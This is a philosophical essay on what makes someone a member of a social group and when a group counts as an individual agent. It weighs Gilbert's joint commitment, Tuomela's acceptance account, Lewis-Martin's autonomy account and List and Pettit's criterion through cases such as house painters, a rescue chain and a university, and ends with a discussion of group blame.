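Margaret Gilbert, another philosopher of social groups, starts from joint commitment, in which two or more people together commit themselves to doing something as a body. Her best-known example is two people walking together. If one of them strides ahead, the other is entitled to rebuke him, which she would not be if they merely happened to be walking side by side. Neither walker can cancel the joint commitment alone, whereas a person can drop a plan of her own whenever she likes.

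In *Joint Mental States and Quasi-Agential Groups*, Roelofs discusses a case in which two people are doing something together and both privately lose their resolve before they finish. Gilbert thinks that until they say so, they still jointly intend to finish, although neither individually intends it. Roelofs sees the appeal of this view but disagrees, because he thinks what remains is mainly the binding commitment each made to the other. He seems right about intention, since neither is now inclined to continue. But the case supports Gilbert on membership. Both are still parties to the commitment, so people do not leave a group just by losing interest.

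Tuomela's collective commitment is similar to Gilbert's joint commitment. Hindriks notes that both carry mutual obligations, and *Group Morality and Moral Groups* mentions a norm in we-mode groups that restricts a member's right to leave without permission. Tuomela objects that Gilbert's account is circular, because Gilbert explains doing something together by a joint commitment to do it "as a body", which seems to mean doing it together. The objection is weak coming from Tuomela, who accepts a similar circularity in his own account of we-intentions.

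For Gilbert, the members of a group are the parties to its joint commitment, and each can demand that the others do their part. A customer who has ordered a wedding cake can also complain if it does not arrive, but her claim comes from a commitment to supply the cake, not from the joint commitment to run the bakery.

Employees are harder to account for. Ann can resign with a month's notice, even if her colleagues object. Gilbert could answer that everyone agreed to this exit in advance. But Ann may have only signed a contract with the bakery, without committing herself to anything with her colleagues. If the bakery is a party to that contract, it must already exist, so her commitment cannot have created it. The founders' joint commitment might have created it, but the account would then need another rule to explain how later employees become members.

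### Pauer-Studer on a group's constitution

Pauer-Studer, in *A Constitutive Account of Group Agency*, argues that a group's identity lies in the norms and principles that make it the kind of organisation it is. She is responding to List and Pettit, who begin by treating an agent as anything that turns beliefs and desires into action, as a robot does. They then look for a decision procedure that avoids the inconsistencies of majority voting. Pauer-Studer replies that a procedure is only a means, and that nobody can judge whether it suits a group without knowing what the group is for. A government, for example, has to justify its decisions, so adding up its members' preferences may not be enough.

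Pauer-Studer takes the idea of a constitutive standard from Christine Korsgaard. A house must have walls and a roof arranged to give shelter, so a shabby house is still a house, but a pile of bricks isn't one. She follows David Velleman in thinking that the standard for agents is that their actions make sense to them. What makes sense for a group depends on its constitution, including its legal form, structure and aims. Members therefore can't just impose their own goals on the group, but must decide in light of its constitution.

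One of Pauer-Studer's examples is the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which split into an accounting branch and a consulting branch in 1989. The branches competed harshly, which made no sense for a firm that wanted commercial success. The comparison with a shabby house suggests that the firm was still one agent, although a poor one. But she does not say how bad such a conflict must become before there are two agents.

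Her account suggests a test of membership, though she does not offer one herself either. Members are the people whom the constitution authorises to decide or act for the group, and who must follow its norms when they do. Members of the public can ask a company to justify itself, but they are not subject to its constitution, so the test does not count them as members of the company. The test works well for a university with written statutes but is harder to apply to a family business that has never recorded who may decide what.

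### Members who do not know the aim

During the Manhattan Project, thousands of people enriched uranium for the atomic bomb at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Many watched dials and turned knobs without knowing what the machines were for. Lewis-Martin calls such people "goal-blind", a term he takes from Hans Jonas, who distinguished having a purpose from serving one. Someone can set a goal, divide the work into small pieces and give each to a person who knows nothing about the whole.

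Lewis-Martin concludes that Tuomela greatly overestimates how much members know and agree on. Social pressure and the need for money are enough to make people do their part, so in his view a group can accept something without its members collectively accepting it.

Tuomela can answer part of this objection because he distinguishes operative members, who have the authority to decide or act for the group, from the others. Corlett and Strobel, in *R. Tuomela, Social ontology*, note that his 2013 book concentrates on institutional groups that authorise some members in this way. If a company's directors adopt a plan, the other members need only accept it tacitly, and his definition is satisfied even if some of them ought to accept it but don't. General Groves and Robert Oppenheimer knew what Oak Ridge was for, so Tuomela can count it as part of a group effort despite the workers' ignorance. Jonas's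 own example also includes someone who has the purpose and divides up the work, so it shows that a group can contain many people who don't know its goal, but not that it can consist entirely of them.

The distinction does not explain why goal-blind workers ought to accept the aim. In a choir, members have this duty because they helped make the rules or joined knowing them. The Oak Ridge workers could not knowingly accept an aim their employers hid from them. They did know they worked there, which matters because membership presupposes mutual knowledge of who the members are, according to ProtoSociology's *Social Ontology and Collective Intentionality*. They also knew their work was for the war, and Tuomela could say they accepted this much. But an aim as vague as helping win the war would not distinguish Oak Ridge from a shipyard.

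Tuomela concedes that a typical company is at best an approximate we-mode group. Its employees choose neither their leaders nor its ethos, and many submit to both for money. He could count their grudging obedience as acceptance, but then "acceptance" would mean little more than doing the job, and his account of such companies would be close to one on which a group consists of activities. If he does not count it, employees belong because they hold posts, and acceptance explains only how the owners and directors form a group. Either way, Lewis-Martin's objection shows that acceptance fails as a general test of membership, but not that there are no group agents on Tuomela's account.

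### Are machines parts of a firm or its tools?

Lewis-Martin also objects that Tuomela's account leaves out the automated side of a group. Companies use machines to make parts and other machines to repair them, and software to run websites, place advertisements and collect data. Lewis-Martin writes that ignoring all this is like describing a human body without its skin, fat or bones.

Tuomela does not find it plausible that buildings and tools partly constitute an organisation, even if the organisation needs them. However, he has also described corporations as sometimes including their material possessions. Calling a machine a tool may be correct, but it does not establish whether the machine is part of the organisation. A tool is something an agent uses, so we need to know where the agent ends before we can say what its tools are.

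The activity version of the autonomous individuation account gives a better answer. It counts Ann's baking as part of the bakery, but not Ann herself. Likewise, the mixing of the dough can be part of the bakery even if the mixing machine is not. If software orders flour whenever stocks run low, the ordering keeps the baking going, and income from the baking pays for the software. The ordering therefore belongs to the closed network, as it would if a clerk did it.

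This answer has a problem, because another company may run the software on its own computers for hundreds of bakeries. If Ann's bakery closes, the ordering of its flour stops but the software keeps running. So whether the process is precarious depends on how we describe it, as it did with the night guard. Tuomela avoids this problem by asking who holds a position.

He can also explain many automated actions without treating machines as members. If a company's software places an advertisement, the company acts through the people with authority who installed it, much as someone who sets an alarm clock is responsible for waking the neighbours. *Collective Intentionality and Causal Powers* argues that only some powers of social entities depend on collective attitudes. A company can dismiss an employee only because people recognise its authority to do so, but its pumps can poison a river regardless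 of what anyone accepts.

The two accounts disagree about a business with no people in it. For Tuomela, an organisation whose positions are all empty cannot act. Lewis-Martin, again following Jonas, says that there need not be any members. If the organisation's machines went on making goods, selling them and paying for their own repairs, it could count as an individual under the autonomous individuation account. Tuomela could reply that such a system might be an agent but would not be a group. That seems fair, since his theory concerns what people do together.

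### Does Tuomela say what makes a group an individual?

Lewis-Martin does not want to reject Tuomela's theory entirely. He suggests that it really describes how groups and their human members interact, and leaves open what makes a group one distinct thing. The circularity in Tuomela's definitions gives some support to this. Tuomela says a group exists when its members accept an ethos as their group's, but we need to know which group it is to know who its members are. Bayne raised a similar problem about Rovane's notion of a point of view.

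In practice, founders can avoid this circularity. Six people in a room can identify one another before they are a choir, agree that they are now one, and then decide how to admit others. Tuomela also explains what distinguishes two groups with the same members and how a group survives when its members change. These are questions about individuality, so the theory offers more than Lewis-Martin suggests. The suggestion is more accurate for large companies, where acceptance by the owners and directors leaves out much of what the company does.

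Lewis-Martin may need Tuomela's account of positions and their duties to explain why a baker belongs to a bakery and a regular customer doesn't, since operational closure alone does not explain this. He could treat assigning and enforcing these duties as activities within the closed network. But closure would not explain why holding a position makes someone a member, so he would still need Tuomela for that.

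The accounts give different results when a group has acceptance or activity but not both. Suppose a village history society has not met for five years, but its members still think of themselves as members and it still has its written rules. Tuomela can say that the society still exists and could act again tomorrow. On the autonomous individuation account, it is not an individual, because no activities are sustaining one another. Suppose instead that the staff, managers and even owners of a factory have stopped believing in its official aims, but all keep working because everyone else does and they need the income. Lewis-Martin can count the factory as an individual as long as its activities keep one another going. Tuomela can agree only if working without conviction counts as acceptance.

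## Four test cases: house painters, rescuers, a company and a university

Lewis-Martin applies his account to two people painting a house, a painting company, a chain of strangers who rescue a swimmer, and a university. Philosophers of group agency disagree about some of these cases. The cases test his account because he has to use the same definition of autonomy in each and accept whatever it implies.

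### List and Pettit's criterion and the verdicts

List and Pettit's 2011 book gives the main functional alternative. They hold that an agent has states that represent how things are, states that motivate it, and a capacity to process both and act on them. Pauer-Studer notes that they treat these conditions as jointly sufficient, so they don't separately require an agent to be an individual. List (2019) says in *Group Responsibility* that even a thermostat can meet the conditions, because it registers the temperature, has a target and switches the heating on or off. But the conditions do not settle whether the boiler is part of this agent. For groups, List and Pettit add that the agent must survive changes of membership, and that we can identify it over time by how its beliefs and desires evolve. Lewis-Martin objects that we first need to know whose beliefs and desires they are.

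List defends the reality of group agents by appealing to science. If economists and political scientists can't explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents, we have good but not conclusive reason to think they are agents. On this view, a group's agency is a fact about the group, but the evidence for it comes from successful explanation, not from how the group maintains itself.

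The table gives the verdicts of the four accounts. "Stated" means that the philosophers themselves give the verdict, and "inferred" means that it follows, sometimes loosely, from what they say.

| Case | Lewis-Martin (autonomy) | Rovane | Tuomela | List and Pettit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people painting a house | No (stated) | Probably not (inferred) | Yes (stated) | No (inferred) |
| Painting company with two roles | Yes, if the roles depend on each other (stated) | Only if the partners reason as one (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Yes, if it can adapt its plans (inferred) |
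| Chain of rescuers | Yes (stated) | Probably not (inferred) | Yes, if they accept a joint aim (inferred) | No (stated) |
| University | Yes (stated) | Doubtful, though a department may be one (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Yes (stated) |

The verdicts on Rovane's account are the least certain. Painting a house or forming a rescue chain takes coordination but little joint reasoning, so probably neither creates a shared point of view. A university involves a lot of joint reasoning, but mostly within departments and committees that never combine their conclusions.

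### John and Jane paint a house

In Tuomela's example, John and Jane jointly intend to paint their house, and this is enough to make them a group agent. If a friend called Jean joined them and John then dropped out, the group would continue, because Jane and Jean would still accept its aim.

Lewis-Martin disagrees, arguing that John's painting does not enable Jane's because she can go on painting if he hurts himself. The pair therefore lacks operational closure, and Jane's painting is not precarious either. Their agreement may explain why they started, but it has not created a system whose processes depend on one another.

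This verdict depends on how John and Jane divide the work. Suppose Jane can paint the high gables only while John holds the ladder. If he lets go, she has to climb down, and if she stops painting, he has no reason to keep holding it. Each activity then enables the other and would stop without it, so the pair meets the definition of autonomy until they reach the ground-floor windows, where Jane no longer needs the ladder. Lewis-Martin says that the line between mere collectives and group agents is thin, and he might accept this result. But it is odd for an individual's existence to depend on the height of a wall when the couple's plan has not changed.

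### They found a company

John and Jane then set up a painting business. John finds the jobs, gives quotes and arranges dates, and Jane does the painting. An arrow again means that the activity it points to would stop without the activity it comes from.

```
finding jobs ---> painting ---> income
     ^               ^             |
     |               |             |
     +---------------+-------------+
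```

Jane has nothing to paint without John's work. Without hers, the company earns nothing and can no longer pay for advertisements, petrol or paint. All three activities belong to a closed network and would stop without the rest of it. The paint factory is outside the network because it would carry on without this company.

John is as replaceable as Ann was at the bakery, and Lewis-Martin suggests that the business might qualify as a group agent if hired staff could keep it going without either founder. But this tests whether a group can replace its people, and Tuomela's house painters can do that too, as when Jean takes over from John. A better reason to count the company as an individual is that its activities sustain one another.

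Suppose John leaves and Jane takes over his work as well as her own. Lewis-Martin thinks the group agent then disintegrates, leaving one person earning money from her skills. He argues that a group agent's functions are spread over separate entities, so the idea of a group is no longer useful once a single person does everything.

That is a good reason to stop calling the business a group, but the arrows in the diagram have not changed. If the network made the company an individual when John was there, it should still do so now. It would be more consistent to say that the same individual continues with one worker and will become a group again if Jane hires Jean next month. The drawback is that Jane's business is then an individual distinct from Jane, even though she performs all its activities. Company law already accepts something like this, since a company with a single owner can be a separate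 legal person. But Lewis-Martin can't rely on the law here, because he holds that legal requirements have no bearing on whether a group is an agent, and that a drug cartel can be one.

### Strangers form a chain

In List and Pettit's example, several people on a beach see a swimmer in trouble. They form a human chain into the water so that someone can throw a lifebelt without putting anyone else in danger. The rescuers clearly act together, but List and Pettit say they aren't a group agent, because the rescuers have no single system of belief and desire. We therefore couldn't predict what the group would do next.

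Lewis-Martin replies that an agent doesn't need a mind, and that everything the chain does is directed at saving the swimmer. He also thinks List and Pettit's idea of how long an agent must last is arbitrary. The rescuers go their separate ways afterwards, but different agents have different timescales, and this one exists for a single task.

Pettit has since given a reason that does not depend on how long the group lasts. An agent has to be able to pursue its goals in varied circumstances. Nothing about how the rescuers were organised determines what they would have done if there had been a life raft on the beach, or if they had been out hiking and had found a child on a crumbling cliff edge. We could only guess what helpful people would come up with. A church or a club has procedures for making new plans, and it would still have been an agent even if it had closed before needing to use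 them.

Pettit's difficulty is saying how varied the circumstances must be. If the current carries the swimmer sideways, the rescuers can shuffle along to keep up. This is more than a thermostat can do, and List counts thermostats among the simplest agents. Pettit sets a higher standard, since he excludes a sunflower that follows the sun, but he relies on intuition to decide which variations are significant.

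List's appeal to explanation separates the cases better. When people act together on a shared plan, as the rescuers do, we can explain what happens by their individual intentions, without treating the group as a further agent. This works much less well for a large company, whose decisions may come from procedures that no one person controls.

### Are the two verdicts consistent?

Lewis-Martin observes that if someone in the middle of the chain loses strength, the chain breaks and half the rescuers are in danger. He also observes that if someone refuses to take part, the chain is shorter and the job is harder, but the group does not necessarily collapse. This second observation is awkward for him, because he rejects the house painters on the ground that Jane can carry on without John, and she too is left with a harder job.

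He could answer that testing for precariousness means removing the support of the whole network, not just one member. If nine out of ten rescuers leave, the tenth cannot go on forming a chain. If John leaves, Jane loses all the support the pair gave her, but she keeps painting. So the chain can be precarious even if it survives the loss of one rescuer, just as a person can survive the loss of a kidney.

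This makes the verdicts consistent, but it relies heavily on precariousness, which Lewis-Martin considers less important than closure. It also requires a loose reading of closure, on which the rescuers count as alternative supports for one another. On the strict reading, an arrow leads from one rescuer to another only if the second would stop without the first. Suppose nine people are just enough to reach the swimmer and would all give up if any one of them left. Each then enables the others, and the nine form a closed network. If a tenth person joins, any one of them can leave without stopping the rest. This makes the chain safer, but it also removes all the arrows, so the chain no longer counts as an individual.

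The defence also lets in too many groups. Two people carrying a sofa downstairs have to stop if either lets go, so their carrying is closed and precarious. Yet List gives carrying furniture together as a standard example of joint action without a group agent. Similarly, a reading group's discussion ends if all but one person leave, but Lewis-Martin counts reading groups as mere collectives.

He also excludes them on the ground that a mere collective's actions depend on its members' attitudes, whereas a group agent sets the agenda whatever its members think. But the chain also seems to be a mere collective by this standard. The rescuers are there because they want to save the swimmer, and the chain would fall apart if they stopped wanting to. Nothing in the example suggests that the group has any aim besides theirs.

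Lewis-Martin would do better to give up the claim that the chain is a group agent. He could still treat it as an individual for the few minutes it lasts, because on his own view individuality is only one of the criteria of agency. The chain could then fail the normativity criterion, since its only goal is one each rescuer already has. The same answer would apply to the people carrying the sofa. It would also bring his view closer to List and Pettit's without requiring him to say that every agent has beliefs.

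### A university and its students

Lewis-Martin expects nobody to dispute that universities are agents. Academics can't do their jobs without administrators, managers and students to teach. Students need someone to enrol them, and staff need someone to pay them. He concludes that all of a university's processes maintain others, and that the university would quickly start to deteriorate if one of them stopped.

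This is too strong, even for a process as important as research. Suppose a university gets nearly all its income from fees, and its students would come whether or not the staff did research. Teaching income pays for the research, but the research doesn't keep anything else going. On a map of the university's processes, research would have an arrow coming in and none going out, like a cell's waste heat. Other universities depend on research grants or on a reputation for research that attracts students, so their research belongs to the closed network. Whether research is part of a university therefore depends on its finances, which most academics wouldn't expect.

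The students themselves raise a more general problem. Lewis-Martin lists students among those on whom the university's processes depend, and treats what they do as part of the system. But he says that customers are not part of a business, although the business needs them. The company's earlier diagram had no customers in it because the arrow from finding jobs to painting skipped a step. John's quote leads to painting only if a homeowner accepts it. With this step added, and with the university drawn at the same level of detail, the main loops look like this:

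```
PAINTING COMPANY
finding jobs -> customers' orders -> painting -> income
     ^                                             |
     +---------------------------------------------+

UNIVERSITY
admissions -> students' studying -> teaching -> fee income
     ^                                             |
     +---------------------------------------------+
```

The company's and the university's loops have the same structure, with customers' orders playing the same role as studying. Each activity sustains its organisation and would stop without it, like buying bread at Ann's bakery. If closure and precariousness are the only criteria, either both activities are part of their organisations or both are part of the environment.

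Lewis-Martin could try to separate them by roles. A student has a place at the university, with rights and duties that last until she graduates or leaves, while someone who wants a wall painted has no place in the company. This fits Tuomela's view of a group agent as a structure of positions, which *Response to Michael Schmitz's paper* describes as a system of tasks and rights. But a homeowner who signs a contract also acquires tasks and rights. She has to clear the rooms and pay a deposit, and can insist that Jane finish the job. To say which tasks and rights belong to a position in the company and which belong to a contract with it, we would already need to know who is inside the company.

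One possible answer is Pettit's, that members of a group agent knowingly go along with what it requires of them and accept that others have their own parts to play, even if reluctantly. His examples of a corporation's members are shareholders, directors, managers and workers. Knowingly helping to keep a group going can't be enough for membership. A villager may buy her bread at the local shop precisely to keep it open, but she isn't a member of the business, because she doesn't take instructions from it. Membership therefore depends on the group's authority to tell people what to do, which is not part of closure.

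Control is another possible criterion, and it resembles the closure of constraints that some biologists use for organisms. The university sets timetables, essays and examinations, so it directs much of what its students do as students, whereas the painting company has little influence over what homeowners do. But control comes in degrees. A customer at a self-service checkout follows instructions at every step, while a doctoral student may go months without any. Professors often have even more freedom, since many universities let them choose their own research topics. If control determined the boundary, the customer at the checkout could be further inside the shop than a professor is inside the university.

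A third possible criterion is timescale. Students usually stay for years and most customers come and go, but some people use the same shop for thirty years, and a visiting lecturer may teach at a university for a week. Lewis-Martin would also have trouble using this criterion, because he counts a chain of rescuers that lasts a few minutes as an agent. He would have to explain why a short-lived group can be an agent when a short-lived contribution can't be part of one.

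The simplest way to keep the definition, already available for the bakery, is to count ordering and studying as parts but not the customers and students themselves. This treats the two cases alike and adds no new criterion. But Lewis-Martin would have to withdraw his claim that customers merely support a business from outside, or restrict it to the customers as people. He would still need to appeal to positions or authority to explain why we call students members of a university but don't call homeowners members of a painting company.

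### Who is to blame

An agent can do harm without deserving blame, as a fox does when it kills a hen. List gives three conditions for holding an agent responsible. The agent must be able to make moral judgments about its choices and act on them, have reasonable access to the information it needs, and control what it chooses. A group can meet the first condition if it has procedures for checking whether a plan is wrong and dropping it if it is. Autonomy in the enactive sense doesn't guarantee such procedures. So Lewis-Martin can identify a group that needs changing, but needs something more to show that it deserves blame.

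List uses an example from Pettit to show why this matters. In 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found carelessness about safety throughout the company that ran the ferry, but the law did not hold anyone responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List points out that this doesn't show that the company itself was responsible, because there might be harms for which nobody is sufficiently to blame. To conclude that it was responsible, we first have to show that it met his three conditions. If it didn't, he suggests, it should never have had permission to run ferries. He proposes that powerful organisations should have to show that they are fit to be held responsible before they receive a licence to operate.

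The disagreement between Tuomela and Lewis-Martin affects who is to blame when the house painters cause harm. Suppose John sands off old lead paint without putting down sheets while Jane is out, and the dust contaminates a neighbour's vegetables. If the pair is a mere collective, the neighbour should blame John for what he did, and Jane only for what she did or should have prevented. Tuomela and Mäkelä (2016), in *Responsibility of Groups*, hold that when a group that acts in the we-mode is responsible for something, its members are jointly responsible too, and each is responsible, as a member, for the others' contributions. If the painters are such a group, Jane would share the blame for the sanding. She could escape at least part of it if she had taken no direct part in causing the harm and had publicly objected to it.

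Sharing the blame seems fair if they had agreed to save time by leaving out the sheets. It seems harsh on Jane if John ignored their agreement. Tuomela and Mäkelä hold that when members intentionally act against a group's ethos, the action is not really the group's, even if outsiders think it is. This rule protects Jane if John ignored the agreement intentionally, but it could also protect a company whose managers knowingly ignore its official policy of putting safety first. To avoid this, the ethos would have to be what the company actually works by, whatever its policy documents say.

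Calling the rescuers' chain an agent adds very little. If it breaks because one person lets go to answer his phone, he alone is to blame. Lewis-Martin wanted to identify group agents because we might have to restructure them or change their incentives, but this chain has ceased to exist by the time anybody could do that.

The painting company is small enough for individual blame to cover most cases, but John's departure complicates this. The firm might damage several houses through careless work before he leaves. If the group agent disintegrates when Jane takes over his job, the agent that did the damage no longer exists, and a partner could end the company's responsibility just by resigning. If the company continues as the same individual, as the unchanged arrows suggest, a court can still order it to pay for repairs.

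Universities are the strongest case for blaming a group as well as its members, because their decisions can differ from what any member wanted. List describes a more extreme version of the discursive dilemma that the bakery's partners faced. Each of three judges rejects a different one of the three conditions required for liability, so none of them thinks the defendant is liable. But if the court votes on each condition separately, each passes two to one, and the court finds him liable. A university panel could wrongly expel a student in the same way. Nobody voted for the expulsion or believed it was justified, so we can't blame anyone for supporting it. We can still ask who chose the procedure, and whether the university had any way to notice the mistake.

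According to List, individuals may share responsibility for what a group agent does if they knowingly and willingly carried it out, authorised it or designed the organisation that did it. A homeowner who hired a careless painter has usually done none of these things, and neither have students when their university conceals a safety report, even if their studying belongs to its closed network. But if a court fines the university, the money may come out of the income that pays for teaching, and the students will then bear part of the cost whether or not they count as part of the university.
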